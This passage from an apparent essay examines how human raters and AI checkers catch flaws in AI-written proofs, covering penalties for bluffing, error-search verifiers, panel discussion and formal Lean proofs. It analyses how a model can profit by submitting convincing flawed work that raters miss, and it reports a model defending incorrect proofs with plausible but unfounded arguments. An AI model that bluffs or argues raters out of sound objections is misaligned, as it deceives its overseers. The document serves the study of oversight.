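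Whether such a penalty works depends on how often raters catch the flaws. Suppose a model has a convincing attempt that is sound with probability 0.2. It gains one point if raters approve the attempt and loses one if they reject it. If raters always approve sound attempts and catch a flawed one with probability *c*, the expected score for submitting is

0.2 + 0.8(1 − 2c) = 1 − 1.6c.

Leaving the answer blank is better only if *c* exceeds 0.625. Raters who usually miss the flaw would reward bluffing unless the developer increases the penalty.

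### Showing raters the possible flaw

Checking a suspected flaw is usually easier than finding one. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) gives an example from Tirole (1985), a published paper with incorrect results. Whenever the researchers asked an AI model about the paper's proof, the model's first response was that the proof was correct. AI made it easier to check a flaw that a person already suspected, but it didn't reliably find the flaw unaided.

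Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges some of this help. After several hundred proofs, an AI model began to list possible problems in each one, without giving a verdict. The judges said this made them faster and better at spotting errors. How often they agreed with the model's own verdicts didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that they had simply started to follow it. But nobody measured whether the judges' accuracy improved, and all of them could now miss a problem that the list left out.

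In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the mathematician Shurui Liu describes a system that applies this idea. One AI agent goes through a proof piece by piece and flags possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and how serious it is. The tests deliberately used weak models to imitate problems too hard for a checker to judge reliably. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

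| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Propose errors, then check each | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a specially trained checker | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could meet the 5% limit only by passing everything. Searching for errors also beat voting when both used the same amount of computation. This is good evidence that looking for a flaw can help more than adding votes on the same question.

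Better checking may still not be enough when most attempts are flawed. If one in five attempts is sound and the rates on the Putnam proofs apply, about 72% of the attempts the majority vote passes are flawed, compared with about 55% for the error search and 30% with the trained checker.

Liu, who helped develop the system, also reports that it found an error in a draft number theory proof that leading AI models had missed in twelve rounds of review. In eleven preprints that OpenAI had released, it found nontrivial mistakes that experts then confirmed, although the main conclusions survived revision. These are selected successes, and Liu doesn't give a false alarm rate, but they show that reviewers can repeatedly approve work that contains real flaws.

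### Discussion before voting

Discussion could give human raters the same advantage, if a rater who sees a flaw can explain it to the rest. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of noticing the flaw in a convincing argument. The table compares a silent vote with a discussion in which anyone who notices the flaw persuades the whole panel.

| Raters | Silent majority rejects the flawed argument | Discussion leads to rejection |
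|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 78% |
| 11 | 25% | over 99% |

When reasoning is persuasive but flawed, adding raters makes a majority vote without discussion less accurate. More raters can help when they discuss the reasoning, because only one of them has to find the flaw. Results from Trouche and colleagues suggest that one person can be enough on short problems. This is less certain for proofs, since most of the mathematicians who had accepted the calculus proof in the 2013 study by Inglis and colleagues kept their verdict after seeing an objection.

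The panel also has to recognise bad objections. If each of eleven raters has a 10% chance of raising a mistaken objection to a sound argument, there is a 69% chance that someone will. A panel that gave in to every objection would reject most sound arguments. But if the model is allowed to defend its own work, it might talk raters out of a good objection. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, a model defended incorrect proofs with plausible but unfounded arguments.

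The experts in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* discussed only their larger disagreements, so a flaw that both had overlooked would never come up. A developer could also have raters discuss a random sample of unanimous approvals and ask someone to argue against each one.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, a proof can be checked in a way that doesn't depend on how convincing people find it. If it is written in a formal language such as Lean, it passes only if a small, trusted program can verify every step. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that ten papers a year with formally verified proofs would be more useful than 100 AI-written papers of which one is wrong, because a mathematician who doesn't know which one is wrong would have to check all 100.

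Formal proofs can also be far too long for any human panel to judge step by step. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Liu recounts that the mathematician L. Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he had found it by working with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge released the proof as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.

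Even when a machine has checked a proof, people have to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim. When OpenAI released a machine-checked result about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, critics disputed whether the formal version captured the informal claim. Comparing the two statements is much less work than checking a whole proof, but most raters could still get it wrong.

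A formal proof doesn't show that the English explanation accompanying it is sound. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten results that came with formal proofs. It found no remaining confirmed substantive errors in the main results, but warned that this didn't mean people had independently reconstructed every informal proof. A developer who trains a model on its written explanations would still need some way to judge them.

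Most arguments outside mathematics and programming have no formal version. A program can check the arithmetic in a policy analysis, but not whether two cities are similar enough for a comparison to hold. Yang and colleagues note that without exact checks, the scores of reward models and AI judges remain stand-ins for the real goal, and become easier to exploit the less they depend on independent evidence.
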